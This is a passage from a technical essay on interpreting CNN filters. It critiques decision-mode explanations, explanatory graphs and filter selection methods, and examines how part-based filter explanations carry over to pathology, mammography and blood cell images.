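If a network recognises standing birds by their heads and flying birds by their wings, separate decision modes can preserve this difference, but merging the modes weakens it. The table shows how the shared direction **ḡ** changes when the flying bird C from the earlier example joins groups of standing birds similar to A and B.

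| Images in the group | Head weight | Wing weight | Feet weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| C and 2 standing birds | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| C and 9 standing birds | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| C and 99 standing birds | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

If C's pooled activations are (0.6, 1.0, 0.2), its own rationale attributes 73% of the total to the wings and 25% to the head. The weights of the largest group attribute 16% to the wings and 66% to the head. The merged mode describes the standing birds well but misrepresents what the network used for C.

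Merging two modes earns a reward of 1 for having one mode fewer, so a flying bird keeps its own mode only if merging it would reduce the sum of the log P values by more than 1. A pose that appears in only a few photographs probably seldom meets this condition. The second layer of the published bird tree has five modes for 11,800 photographs. That is up to 2,360 photographs per mode on average, so each mode is likely to cover several poses. Zhang and colleagues show typical images for these modes but don't test whether the modes correspond to poses.

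Of the published explanations for the three datasets, only those for the ILSVRC animals, which used hand-named filters, could have been based on wings. The four part names for CUB200-2011 don't include wings, and in the merged parts for VOC Part, wings are part of the torso.

Few filters may be available for such parts. In a separate exercise, Zhang and colleagues labeled the filters of a VOC Part bird network by hand, using finer part names. They assigned 36.5% to the torso, 21.2% to the neck, 19.2% to the head, 11.5% to the wings, 5.8% to the feet, and 5.8% to the hip and tail. These percentages are all multiples of 1/52, which suggests that the researchers labeled 52 filters, including six for wings and three for feet.

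The measure of part interpretability also penalises a filter that detects a rare appearance of a part, because it is calculated over every image that shows the part. A filter that detected spread wings perfectly but responded to nothing else would score at most 0.05 if 5% of the photographs showed spread wings. It would score lower than a filter that responded unreliably to torsos.

### How large a rare contribution a mode can drop

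Merging can also remove a filter, because each mode uses **α** to select its filters and incurs a penalty of λ for each one it keeps. The published equations imply a threshold for rare contributions, although Zhang and colleagues don't derive it. Suppose a filter is active in only one image in a group of n, where it contributes c points to the normalised score. Suppose also that the other filters reproduce all the scores exactly and that the constant b doesn't change.

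If the mode drops the filter, the prediction for that one image is wrong by c, which adds c²/n to the average squared error. Keeping the filter costs λ, so the mode keeps it only if

$$
\frac{c^2}{n}>\lambda=10^{-6}\sqrt{n}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c>\sqrt{\lambda n}=10^{-3}\,n^{3/4}
$$

For 100 images, λ is 0.00001 and the threshold is about 0.032. Dropping a filter that contributes 0.05 would add 0.000025 to the error, which is more than λ, so the mode keeps it. Dropping a filter that contributes 0.02 would add only 0.000004, so the mode drops it. Letting b adjust hardly changes the result.

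| Images in the group | Smallest contribution the mode keeps |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 2,360 | 0.34 |

The threshold rises as groups merge, so a filter can be present in a low node and missing from the node above it. The threshold is lower for filters that are active in more images. In a group of 100, a filter that contributes equally to ten images reaches the threshold with only about 0.01 points in each.

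These thresholds are small for a real network. Each VGG-16 filter's map has 196 positions, so by definition its pooled activation averages 196 over the images used to calculate its mean activation. In a rationale of length 1 with 512 equally large weights, each weight is about 0.044, and an average filter contributes around 8.7 points. A threshold of 0.032 is less than half a percent of that, so the penalty alone should remove only very minor contributions, even in large groups.

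Averaging the weights is probably the greater danger for rare features. It can also make a mode drop a filter that contributes a lot, because in practice the other filters don't reproduce the scores exactly. If a wing filter raises the score for one bird but has a negative weight in the group's shared direction, keeping it makes the prediction for that bird worse, so the mode may drop it even without a penalty for keeping filters.

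### Why rare filters hardly affect the comparison

A filter's weight in the pooled rationale is proportional to its mean activation, s_d. The rescaling prevents filters with very large activations from being overlooked, but a filter can also have a low mean, and therefore a low weight, because it is rarely active. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this consequence of the equations.

Suppose a head filter fires in every photograph and a wing filter fires in one of every hundred. Both fire equally strongly, and each unit of activation raises the score by the same amount. The wing filter's mean activation is then a hundredth of the head filter's. If each filter's pooled activation is divided by its mean and the head filter has a weight of 0.8, the wing filter has a weight of 0.008. In a photograph of a flying bird, the wing filter's scaled activation is a hundred times the head filter's, so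 both filters contribute equally to the bird's score.

The cosine comparison uses only the weights. Suppose the head and feet have weights of 0.8 and 0.6 for each of two flying birds, but the wings raise the first bird's score and lower the second's by the same amount. This can happen if different hidden units are on. With wing weights of 0.8 and −0.8, the cosine similarity would be 0.22. With the rescaled weights of 0.008 and −0.008, it is 0.9999, so the two rationales look nearly identical even though the wings had opposite effects on the scores.

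The algorithm chooses merges by log E, so a rare filter can still affect which images are grouped together by affecting their scores. But it has almost no effect on the path a new image takes down the tree, which depends on cosine similarity, so a photograph with a rare feature follows the path that suits its common features. Replacing s_d with the filter's mean over only the images in which it is active would remove this bias against rare filters and still correct for differences in strength.

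### Splitting a filter into several patterns

If a filter responds to different things in different images, such as a cat's face in some and the back of its head in others, one option is to describe each pattern separately instead of giving the filter a single name.

In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (2017), Quanshi Zhang and his co-workers build an explanatory graph of the part patterns that the filters of an already trained network detect. The graph has a layer for each of several convolutional layers, and each node represents one part pattern within one filter. An edge connects two nodes in neighbouring layers if their patterns tend to appear together at a stable distance from each other. Learning the graph requires no part annotations.

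*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018) builds a graph for VGG-16 that covers four of the 13 convolutional layers, with 40 nodes for each filter in the lower two and 20 for each filter in the upper two. Each layer has 512 filters, so the graph has 61,440 nodes. The algorithm starts at the top layer and works down. It treats a filter's activations as a mixture of sources, one for each node, plus an extra source for activations that fit no node. It then alternates between matching activations to nodes and adjusting the nodes' positions, for 20 rounds.

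A node in the top layer has a typical position in the cropped image. Each node in the lower layers is linked to 15 nodes in the layer above, and their positions in the current image predict where its pattern should be. To find the pattern, the program multiplies each unit's activation by how well the unit's position fits the expected position, and chooses the unit with the highest product.

Suppose a filter's activation is 6 at a cat's head and 4 at its legs, and the position fit for each node is 1 at its expected place and 0.1 at the other. The head node scores 6 at the head and 0.4 at the legs, so it selects the head. The leg node scores 0.6 at the head and 4 at the legs, so it selects the legs. If the legs are out of view, the leg node still selects the unit at the head, but its low score of 0.6 is a sign that the legs may be missing.

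The next table compares the location instability of ordinary filters and graph nodes on the CUB200-2011 birds. The VAE-GAN is a network that generates images, and the graph describes its encoder.

| Network | Ordinary filters | Graph nodes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.140 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.133 | 0.085 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.135 | 0.086 |
| VAE-GAN | 0.194 | 0.107 |

Unlike the original filter-loss experiments, these experiments include residual networks and need no special layers or loss. For VGG-16, the nodes' instability is slightly lower than the interpretable filters' 0.076 on the same dataset. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used the 20 strongest images for each node but 100 images for each interpretable filter.

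The comparison with ordinary filters also favours the graph. It uses the 500 highest-scoring nodes, which are less than 1% of the VGG-16 graph, and the 500 most active filters, which would be nearly all the filters of one layer. The graph also uses position to decide which activation belongs to a node, which gives it an advantage on location instability, a measure of how consistent those positions are. A fixed point in each cropped photograph would be a useful baseline, because it would show how much stability comes from the cropping alone.

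A second experiment used the nodes to locate named parts with very few human-annotated examples. This is stronger evidence because the error is the distance to the part itself. On CUB200-2011, the normalised error was 0.086, compared with 0.233 for the next best method. On VOC Part, it averaged 0.177, compared with 0.244. The graph did better for five of the six VOC Part animals, but for cows its error was 0.258, compared with 0.220 for the best alternative.

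The graph separates patterns mainly by position, so it can split a filter that mixes a cat's head and legs. It probably can't split one that responds to the face and the back of the head, because both appear in the same place. The method of Hesse and colleagues would also miss that mixture, since both patterns belong to cats. The graph doesn't show how many patterns a filter contains either, because the researchers set the number of nodes in advance.

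Explanatory graphs locate patterns but don't calculate how much each one contributes to the score. The exact rationale could provide this, since it has a separate weight for every position in every feature map. If the weight is 0.5 at both positions in the cat example, the head node contributes 3 points and the leg node 2, instead of a filter called "head" contributing all 5. Zhang and colleagues note that the decision tree could in theory use part features extracted from ordinary filters, but they prefer the filter loss because it usually gives more meaningful features.

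### Names with "or", and names for weak activations

A description can also list several patterns. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends Network Dissection from single concepts to logical formulas. The method searches for a combination of concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", whose labelled regions overlap most with the filter's active regions. A formula such as "cat's face or back of cat's head" would describe the mixed filter correctly if the dataset has labels for both.

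Longer formulas should be checked on new images. A longer formula can always fit the images used for the search at least as well as a shorter one, so a long list of terms joined by "or" may partly describe noise. It is also unclear from an "or" formula which pattern is present in a particular photograph. If the filter contributes 5 points, we can only attribute them to "face or back of head" until we look at the image.

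La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a Fuller Understanding of Neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide a filter's activations into ranges and find a formula for each range. A filter might respond strongly to cats' faces and weakly to fur in general. The matrix of filter names could then list it as "head" for strong responses and give no part name for weak ones.

Some recent evidence suggests that weak activations need separate treatment. In *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery*, Guo and Farrell (2025) train filters to detect small distinctive points, such as a bird's beak or a car's logo, using a simpler version of the idea behind the filter loss. The network reduces a feature map to a weighted sum in which the strongest unit has a weight of 1 and every other unit has a small negative weight. If the negative weight is −0.1, a 2×2 map with one 1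 and three 0s gives 1, while a map with four 1s gives 0.7.

Guo and Farrell then displayed images from the whole range of each filter's activations, instead of only the strongest. Many filters responded to several patterns. Images that activated a filter strongly were more likely to contain its main pattern than images that activated it weakly. The filters with the lowest maximum activations often seemed to have learned only noise. Guo and Farrell based these findings on looking at the images, and didn't measure how strongly a filter's activation was related to the presence of its main pattern.

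They therefore keep only the most active filters for each image. That makes sense for finding reliable points, but an explanation of a score must include any weaker filters the network used. The rule could also discard a real feature that the network detects only faintly. Guo and Farrell had a related problem because most filters responded to the most distinctive region, such as a bird's head. They covered that region and trained a second network on the rest of the image, so that it had to learn other parts.

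### Networks that choose their filters for each image

Another approach is to switch off the filters that aren't needed for a given image. *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) adds a small module to most of a network's convolutional layers. Before the layer runs, the module averages each incoming feature map and uses the averages to select which filters to run. A skipped filter contributes exactly zero, so it can't pass on any stray peaks.

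Three training penalties shape these choices. One makes the selection of filters informative about the image's class, another makes the filters' outputs agree with the selection, and the last limits how many filters run. Li and colleagues then divide the filters into those that run for every image, those that run for only some, and those that never run. In VGG-16, the share that run for only some images grows with depth, but even in the last convolutional layer, 60 filters ran for all 50,000 ImageNet test images.

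These counts describe the trained selection, not how an ordinary network behaves. In a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 with Li and colleagues' module but none of the three penalties, only 0.3% of the filters ran for some images and not others. With all three penalties, 30% did. The penalty that links the selection to the class caused nearly all of the increase.

Li and colleagues also covered parts of images with black blocks and recorded which filters switched off. Covering the wheels of a car switched off three filters in VGG-16's twelfth convolutional layer, each of which responded to a different area of the wheel. Covering the wheels of bikes and motorcycles also switched off one of these filters. Covering a cat's eyes, nose or mouth switched off a filter in the eleventh layer, so that filter seemed to depend on the whole face. Two filters in the twelfth layer were more specific, one to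 the mouth and the other to the nose.

Covering the wheel with a black block tests absent parts more directly than comparing categories does. However, Li and colleagues chose the wheel filters for their high overlap with the wheel, so the results don't show how many other filters stayed on or switched off because of the black block itself. The selection reduced VGG-16's accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 71.59% to 71.51%, but ResNet-18 lost about two percentage points.

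In *SINF*, Sayyed and Restuccia (2025) select filters in a trained network without retraining it. They group similar classes and identify the filters that best distinguish the classes within each group. For a new image, a small extra classifier predicts the group from a middle layer's features, and only that group's filters run in the later layers. If the classifier isn't confident enough, the whole network runs.

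Sayyed and Restuccia's measurements support the idea that deeper filters are more specialised. In a ResNet-50, the difference between the average activations for otters and seals was about four times as large in the 49th convolutional layer as in the 40th. Running only the filters selected for an image's group reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, by 0.17 percentage points for VGG-19, 3.75 for VGG-16 and 6.75 for ResNet-50. In at least VGG-16 and ResNet-50, therefore, some filters that were not selected for a group still matter for its images. The method saved less time on a subset of ImageNet, where Sayyed and Restuccia suggest that many filters serve several groups.

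Both methods choose filters by class or group of classes, so they aren't designed to separate standing birds from flying ones, which both belong to the class "bird". Sayyed and Restuccia let users define the groups, so users could try grouping by pose, but that would require pose labels, and the selected filters would still lack part names.

### How to check a rarely active filter

For an existing decision tree, the following procedure would find most of these problems without retraining the network.

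1. Calculate how often each filter is active. Run the network on images with and without the animal, and set each filter's threshold at the level that 95% of its peaks on the images without the animal stay below. Then list the share of the animal's images in which the peak exceeds the threshold. A head filter might exceed it in 90% of bird photographs and a wing filter in 4%.
2. Look at images from the whole range of activations. For each rare filter, include some of the strongest responses, some from the middle and some just above the threshold. If they show different things, the filter needs more than one name or a name that applies only to strong responses.
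3. Follow the filter up the tree. Find the leaves in which it contributes most and record its weight in each node on the way to the root. This shows where a mode drops the filter and where merging with other images dilutes its weight.
4. Test the feature on images chosen to contain it. For wings, these could be 50 photographs of flying birds, with 50 similar photographs of standing birds for comparison. For each photograph, compare the tree's estimate with the image's own rationale and with the fall in the score after removing the filter.

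Random test images are a poor substitute in the last step. If one photograph in a hundred shows a flying bird, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. The results for the two groups also need separate averages. If the tree misses a wing contribution of 1 point in every flying bird but is otherwise correct, its average error over all birds is only 0.01 points.

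## Using part-based filters on images of tissues and cells

Zhang and colleagues tested their decision tree only on photographs of animals, but the same kind of explanation could help pathologists. If a network flags a piece of breast tissue as cancerous, a pathologist wants to know whether the network relied on the nuclei of the cancer cells, on nearby immune cells or on a badly stained patch of the slide.

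The medical studies in this section examine ordinary filters, combinations of filters or whole image regions. None uses the filter loss or decision modes, so they are indirect evidence about the method. But the method's assumptions are specific enough to compare with the images.

### One cell or forty nuclei

A close-up of a single white blood cell is fairly similar to a cropped photograph of a bird. Both show one main object with a few distinct parts, which in the cell are the nucleus and the cytoplasm around it. A nucleus filter would usually have a single peak, and the mask layer would remove little of importance.

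When the cytoplasm surrounds the nucleus like a ring, its centre lies on the nucleus, so the nearest-landmark rule could easily mislabel a cytoplasm filter. Location instability would also be misleading, because a filter that fired at random points on the ring would always be about the same distance from the centre of the nucleus and would look stable.

Part-based filters suit tissue images much less well. Suppose a patch contains 40 nuclei, spread evenly over a 14×14 feature map. The mask keeps at most 25 of the 196 positions, so about five nuclei remain.

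The mask removes information about quantity. Suppose a filter has an activation of 1 at every abnormal nucleus, and one patch has 4 such nuclei while another has 36. Without the mask, the total activations are 4 and 36. With it, the nucleus at the peak keeps its full activation, and only a few neighbours add to it, at reduced strength. If the nuclei lie at random positions and the peak isn't near the edge, the totals average about 1.1 and 2.4, so a ninefold difference shrinks to about twofold.

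The filter loss also pushes the filter to respond more strongly to the five or so nuclei near the peak and more weakly to the other 35. The filter can't do both, because it responds almost identically to nuclei that look alike. It can reduce the penalty only by responding less to nuclei in general or by detecting something rarer, such as an unusually dark nucleus.

The table compares the main assumptions for the three kinds of image.

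| Assumption | Animal photograph | Single white blood cell | Tissue patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image shows one object | Usually | Yes, apart from surrounding red cells | No |
| Each part occurs once | Mostly | Nucleus yes, granules no | No |
| Categories have different parts | Partly | No, every type has a nucleus and cytoplasm | No, healthy and cancerous tissue share many cell types |
| The evidence is a compact shape | Mostly | Partly | Often not |

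Parts shared between categories are a problem because the loss ties each filter to one category. Lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, occur in both healthy and cancerous tissue, for example. If training assigned a lymphocyte filter to "cancer", the loss would penalise it for correctly detecting lymphocytes in healthy patches.

Tissue also lacks a standard orientation. A bird's head is usually above its feet, but pathologists can view a slide either way up, and a gland may point in any direction. Relative positions are therefore much less useful for distinguishing structures.

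The lack of orientation in tissue images makes one of the tree's approximations more accurate. Averaging a filter's 196 weights loses little information if position hardly matters. That is more plausible for a patch cut from a random place in a tissue sample than for a photograph of a bird.

Texture may be the most serious difficulty. Zhang and colleagues say their loss isn't suitable for textures, but many diagnoses depend partly on texture. *WBCAtt+* (Tsutsui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes white blood cells by 11 attributes chosen with pathologists, including the density of the chromatin (the material inside the nucleus), the texture of the cytoplasm and the type of granules in it. Another is the ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm, which isn't a property of any single part.

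A statement such as "the nucleus contributed 60%" would also be less useful for blood cells than the corresponding statement about a bird's head. Every white blood cell has a nucleus, and the types differ in whether it is round, indented or divided into lobes.

### What the filters of a breast cancer network detect

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Deep Learning Frameworks in Lesion Detection*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2022) examined individual convolutional filters in a network for tissue images. They used 27 breast samples with ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the cancer cells are still confined to the milk ducts. They trained the network on 15 samples and tested it on the other 12. One pathologist outlined the lesions and a second confirmed them.

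Hsu and colleagues cut the slides into small patches at high magnification and fine-tuned an AlexNet on 20,000 of them to recognise patches with tumour cells. For each of the 256 filters in the top convolutional layer, they collected the 100 patches with the highest activations and marked the regions that activated the filter.

Although the training labels only distinguished lesions from everything else, the filters responded to recognisable components of tissue. Some fired on tumour cells, and others on lymphocytes, collagen fibres, dead tissue, secretions or the hollow spaces inside ducts. One filter fired on cancerous nuclei, and another on the clear zone in the cytoplasm around them.

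Hsu and colleagues judged 151 of the 256 filters, or 59%, to be recognisable. Only 43 of these detected cell structures such as tumour cells or lymphocytes, so the other 108 detected collagen or another tissue component. These were ordinary filters, which shows that a network for tissue images can have many recognisable filters without a special loss.

The 59% is far higher than the 7% of filters that matched an object part in Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' experiments, but the criteria were very different. Hsu and colleagues accepted a match to any specific cell or tissue and looked only at the strongest responses. They don't say who sorted the filters or whether a second person agreed.

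The marked regions also make an activation's position look more precise than it is. Hsu and colleagues report that each position in the map corresponds to an area about the size of a cancerous nucleus. But in a standard AlexNet, an activation in this layer can depend on a square 163 pixels wide, more than 70% of the input's width. A filter that fires on a nucleus may therefore also use its neighbours, the same kind of leakage as between the beak and the legs.

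### Classifying tissue without positions

In another experiment, Hsu and colleagues discarded all information about position. The original network reduces each feature map to 6×6 numbers before classifying the patch, for a total of 9,216. They replaced these with one average per filter, leaving 256 numbers, and trained three standard classifiers on each version.

| Classifier | Accuracy with 9,216 features (%) | Accuracy with 256 features (%) |
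|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| Support vector machine | 97.4 | 97.6 |
| Random forest | 96.6 | 97.8 |

The complete AlexNet reached 97.8%, so removing the positions barely lowered performance, and it made detection 23% faster. For patches this small, the type and amount of tissue seem to matter, but not its location. This classifier therefore doesn't need a loss that trains each filter to mark one location.

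The result for logistic regression suggests a much simpler explanation than a decision tree, although Hsu and colleagues don't make this point. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability:

$$
\text{score}=b+\sum_{d=1}^{256}w_d\,\bar{x}_d
$$

Here x̄ is a filter's average activation over the patch, and w is its weight. If a lymphocyte filter has an average activation of 0.2 and a weight of −3, it contributes exactly −0.6 to the score. The weights are the same for every patch, so a single decision mode covers all patches without error, and no tree is needed to summarise them. Someone still has to name the filters, and the explanation applies to this classifier rather than to the original fully connected layers.

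This may not work for larger areas of tissue, where the arrangement of cells matters. In breast cancer, for example, pathologists assess how well the cells still form tubes. An average over the patch can't distinguish cells that form a tube from the same cells scattered.

### How much the unnamed filters know

Hsu and colleagues also tested how much information different groups of filters contain. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 43 filters at a time.

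| Filters used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All 256 | 97.8 |
| The 43 that detect cell structures | 96.1 |
| 43 chosen at random from the unrecognisable ones | 94.7 |
| The 43 most important to the random forest | 97.4 |

The cell-structure filters did better than the unrecognisable ones, as Hsu and colleagues expected, but only by 1.4 percentage points. The researchers drew just one random set, and all the test patches came from 12 cases, so the difference could easily change with another sample. More surprisingly, the unrecognisable filters were enough to classify almost 95% of the patches correctly.

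The 43 most important filters were of mixed types. The next table compares the number of each type with the number expected if importance were unrelated to what a filter detects.

| Kind of filter | In the whole layer | Expected among 43 | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell structure | 43 | 7 | 14 |
| Collagen or other tissue | 108 | 18 | 19 |
| Unrecognisable | 105 | 18 | 10 |

Filters for cell structures were about twice as common as expected, which supports the idea that the classifier depends on some of the same evidence as pathologists. But 29 of the 43 filters detected something else, and in ten cases it was unrecognisable. Some of these filters responded to the cytoplasm of tumour cells near the spaces between tissues, and Hsu and colleagues suggest studying these responses as possible new diagnostic signs.

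A matrix of filter names needs a row for "other", because 105 of the 256 columns would contain a guess if every filter had to have a tissue name.

The accuracies don't show how much the original network relied on each group, because Hsu and colleagues trained a new classifier for every set. The sets probably contain much of the same information. Removing the cell-structure filters from the finished network and leaving everything else unchanged would better test their contribution.

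### Units that respond to whole patches

In an earlier study, *Large scale tissue histopathology image classification, segmentation, and visualization*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2017) asked pathologists about features in a later part of the network. They took a network similar to AlexNet, trained on ImageNet photographs, and used the 4,096 units in its last hidden layer as features for a linear classifier of tumour images.

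A classifier using these features distinguished two grades of brain tumour with 97.5% accuracy on the 40 test images in a public competition. On a second dataset of 717 colon images, it separated cancer from normal tissue with 98.0% accuracy, and was 87.2% accurate when sorting the images into normal tissue and five kinds of cancer.

To find out what the units detected, Xu and colleagues selected those with the largest weights in the classifier and displayed the image patches that activated each one most. For colon cancer, important units responded to cancerous glands and papillary (finger-like) shapes. For normal tissue, they responded to normal glands, clusters of lymph cells, bleeding and fat. Pathologists said that some of the features made clinical sense.

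The units are in a fully connected layer and have no feature maps, so these are not filter-level results. A unit that responds to patches with normal glands may be reacting to several things in those patches, and its activation can't show which. Xu and colleagues displayed only a few units per category, all chosen for their large weights, and they don't report how many units the pathologists checked or how often they agreed.

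One of the two units shown for a subtype called cribriform comedo-type adenocarcinoma responded to bleeding. Xu and colleagues suggest that this reflects an undiscovered correlation between bleeding and this cancer. But there were only 45 images of the subtype, half of them used for training, so the pattern is at least as likely to be a coincidence in the sample.

Heat maps from the same classifiers show how much an explanation depends on the network's task. In one example of mucinous carcinoma, which contains large pools of mucus, the heat map for distinguishing cancer from normal tissue highlighted the dense cells but not the mucus, while the one for identifying the subtype highlighted only the mucus. Filter names and contributions from one task therefore don't automatically carry over to another, even for the same slide.

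Patch size matters too. When Xu and colleagues increased the width of the patches from 224 to 672 pixels, accuracy for brain tumours rose from 91.1% to 97.8%. The difference was only three of the 45 images, but the largest patches were also best for both colon tasks. A patch containing just one cell would suit the filter loss better, but it might leave out structures that help with the diagnosis.

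### Explaining a prediction by the size and texture of nuclei

Pathologists describe nuclei by properties such as size and regularity, and software can measure some of these. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) use such measurements to explain a network without labelling any of its filters.

They started with a ResNet that recognised patches of breast tumour with 92% accuracy. From a different dataset, they took 300 patches of breast tissue in which people had outlined the nuclei. They calculated the area of the nuclei and several measures of texture, then looked for a weighted sum of one layer's activations that predicted each measure. The weights for each measure form a direction, **v**, in the space of those activations. Moving the activations in the direction for area, for example, should correspond to larger nuclei.

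The network's sensitivity to a measure is the rate at which its output f changes in that direction:

$$
S=\mathbf{v}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial\boldsymbol{\Phi}}
$$

Φ stands for the layer's activations. If a layer had two filters, with a gradient of (0.8, −0.2) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) for nuclear area, the sensitivity would be 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32, so a small step towards larger nuclei would raise the tumour score. The decision tree uses the same kind of gradient, but multiplies it by each filter's activation instead of by a direction that spans many filters.

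A direction is meaningful only if it predicts the measure well. Graziani and colleagues check this with R², the share of the variation in the measure that the direction explains. They then combine it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the sensitivities over many patches:

$$
Br=R^2\cdot\frac{\mu}{\sigma}
$$

The score is large if the direction fits well and the sensitivity is similar in every patch. Graziani and colleagues rescale it so that the strongest measure's score is 1 or −1. The table gives the relevance results and the R² for the deepest layer they tested, using each filter's maximum activation.

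| Measure of the nuclei | R² | Patches in which an increase raises the tumour score (%) | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.60 | 34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast between neighbouring pixels | 0.63 | 72 | 0.27 |
| Uniformity of texture | 0.70 | 5 | −0.53 |
| Correlation between neighbouring pixels | 0.64 | 1 | −1.00 |

The texture results agree with clinical practice, since irregular nuclei are a sign of cancer and a more uniform texture lowered the tumour score in about 95% of patches. The result for area is much less convincing. Pathologists associate enlarged nuclei with tumours, but a larger area raised the score in only about a third of patches, and its average effect was small. Graziani and colleagues describe the explanations as being in line with clinicians' guidelines, but the area results don't support this.

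How they summarised each feature map made a large difference. In the deepest layer, R² for area was 0.60 when they kept only each filter's maximum, 0.52 when they kept the average, and 0.46 without any pooling. As in the experiment by Hsu and colleagues, discarding positions did not hurt performance.

Overfitting is a risk with only 300 patches. Adjusting for the number of features reduced R² for area from 0.34 to 0.16 in the first layer, which has 64 filters. Graziani and colleagues couldn't make this adjustment in the other layers because those layers have more features than the 300 patches.

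The directions belong to a whole layer, so they don't show what an individual filter detects. They can also reflect anything that varies with the measure. If patches with large nuclei also have darker staining, a direction for "nuclear area" may partly represent darkness. The measurements could still help to name filters. Someone could correlate each filter's average activation with nuclear area and texture, and use a name such as "coarse nuclear texture" only for filters that also pass the test on new patches.

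### Locating the cancerous cells

Some diagnoses require an explanation that points to particular cells. One is microvascular invasion, in which cancer cells have entered small blood vessels. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2023) developed a network called LoopNet for this task in *A Loopback Network for Explainable Microvascular Invasion Classification*. They reject methods that approximate a network with decision trees or random forests, because a pathologist needs to know how many cancerous cells there are and where. Decision modes have the same limitation, since even a correct statement that cancer cells contributed 40% of the score wouldn't show where any of those cells are.

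LoopNet has one branch that classifies a whole vessel as healthy or invaded, and another that labels small squares of the image as background, healthy cells or cancerous cells. Each square contains only one or two cells. The training images have a label for the vessel but none for its cells, so the two branches check each other:

1. In healthy vessels, a simple program finds cells by comparing the image with hand-picked examples. All of these cells must be healthy.
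2. In an invaded vessel, the second branch predicts which squares are cancerous.
3. LoopNet hides everything else and classifies the image again. The answer should be "invaded".
4. It then hides the predicted cancerous squares instead. The answer should now be "healthy", and any error in either test helps to correct the second branch.

The training and test data came from about 5,000 vessels in slides of liver cancer. With a ResNet-50 as its base, LoopNet classified 97.5% of the test vessels correctly, compared with 96.6% for the ResNet-50 alone. LoopNet detected 93.0% of invaded vessels, and the ResNet-50 alone detected 88.9%.

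To test the locations, pathologists marked every cancerous cell in another 130 invaded vessels. LoopNet found 94.5% of the cancerous areas, and 71.3% of what it marked was correct. Without the loop, it found none. Three older methods that trace a prediction back to influential regions each found less than 10%. The size of LoopNet's advantage is uncertain, because one of the published overlap scores for these methods is higher than that method's precision and recall allow. The advantage also depends on how Zhang, Shi and colleagues turned the older methods' continuous maps into marked areas.

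The two masking tests are useful for checking any explanation. They test whether the classifier gives the same diagnosis from the marked cells alone, and whether it also does so from the remaining tissue. But they don't prove that the classifier used only the marked cells in the original image. The results also concern image regions, not filters, so they don't show that any filter in LoopNet detects cancer cells.

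The marked vessels contain 23,237 cancerous cells, or about 179 each, so such images are far from meeting the assumption that a part occurs once.

### Mammogram filters named by radiologists

Radiologists have also named individual filters. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) trained four networks, including AlexNet and VGG-16, to recognise patches of mammograms with cancerous lesions. They used Network Dissection to find the patches that activated each filter most, but the names came from the radiologists rather than from a dataset with labelled pixels.

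Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist examined the filters in a web survey. For each filter, the survey showed the highlighted patches and the mammograms they came from. The experts reported whether the patches showed anything recognisable, what it was, and whether it was connected with breast cancer. They could also reject a filter or describe several things, which a fixed list of parts would not have allowed.

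Wu and colleagues compared the descriptions of 134 filters with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting mammograms. Many of the descriptions matched terms that radiologists use, although the training labels indicated only whether a patch contained cancer. One filter responded to masses with spiky edges and another to distorted tissue. Others responded to fatty tissue, the area near the nipple or the muscle behind the breast.

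Some of these filter-level results show why a single part name would be inadequate. The experts described one filter as responding to "calcifications, innumerable", so it can't have a single correct peak. Another responded to calcifications next to masses. The filter for fatty tissue detected a texture. A filter for the chest muscle is easy to name, but the muscle is normal anatomy, so if the filter contributed heavily to a cancer score, that would be a reason to be suspicious of the score.

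Wu and colleagues also found filters with no apparent connection to cancer and others that mixed several signs. They don't report how many of the 134 were clear, or how often the three experts agreed. They selected the filters partly because their strongest patches contained cancer, so the sample probably looks more clinically relevant than the whole layer. They didn't measure how much any filter contributed to a prediction.

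### Describing a cell by its attributes

For white blood cells, attributes are more informative than parts. The dataset of Tsutsui and colleagues contains 10,298 images of five cell types, each image labeled with 11 attributes. It also includes maps that outline the nucleus, cytoplasm, vacuoles (small holes in the cytoplasm), red blood cells and platelets.

Tsutsui and colleagues trained a network to predict the attributes and a linear classifier to identify the cell type from these predictions alone. The classifier achieved an F1 score of 99.40%, compared with 99.54% for a network that classified the image directly. A user can see which attributes contributed most and change one of them. For example, changing the granules from pink to purple shows whether the classifier would still label the cell a neutrophil or switch to basophil.

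The loss of accuracy is larger on harder problems. For recognising a form of leukaemia, the same kind of linear classifier was 86.9% accurate, compared with 91.3% for a network without the attributes. A more complicated classifier was 90.8% accurate using the attributes, but it is harder to interpret.

With the outlines, a network can examine each part separately. In another version of their network, Tsutsui and colleagues cut the image into its components, processed each one alone and combined the results. The F1 score rose from 78.1% to 82.5% for the shape of the nucleus and from 90.1% to 96.9% for vacuoles. This is similar to the early masking that Aniraj and colleagues used to prevent leakage, but the isolation isn't complete, because an image of the cytoplasm alone has a hole in the shape of the nucleus.

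Researchers could use the same labels to name the filters of an ordinary classifier. The outlines would show where a filter fires, and the attributes would show which kind of nucleus or cytoplasm activates it. For example, a filter that fires inside the nucleus and responds much more to lobed nuclei than to round ones could be named "lobed nucleus".

Researchers can misname a filter when the attribute it detects often occurs with another. Lymphocytes, for example, usually have a round nucleus and little cytoplasm, so a filter that detects either feature will be associated with both. Finding out which one it detects requires comparing its responses to cells that have one feature without the other.

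### What expert labels cost

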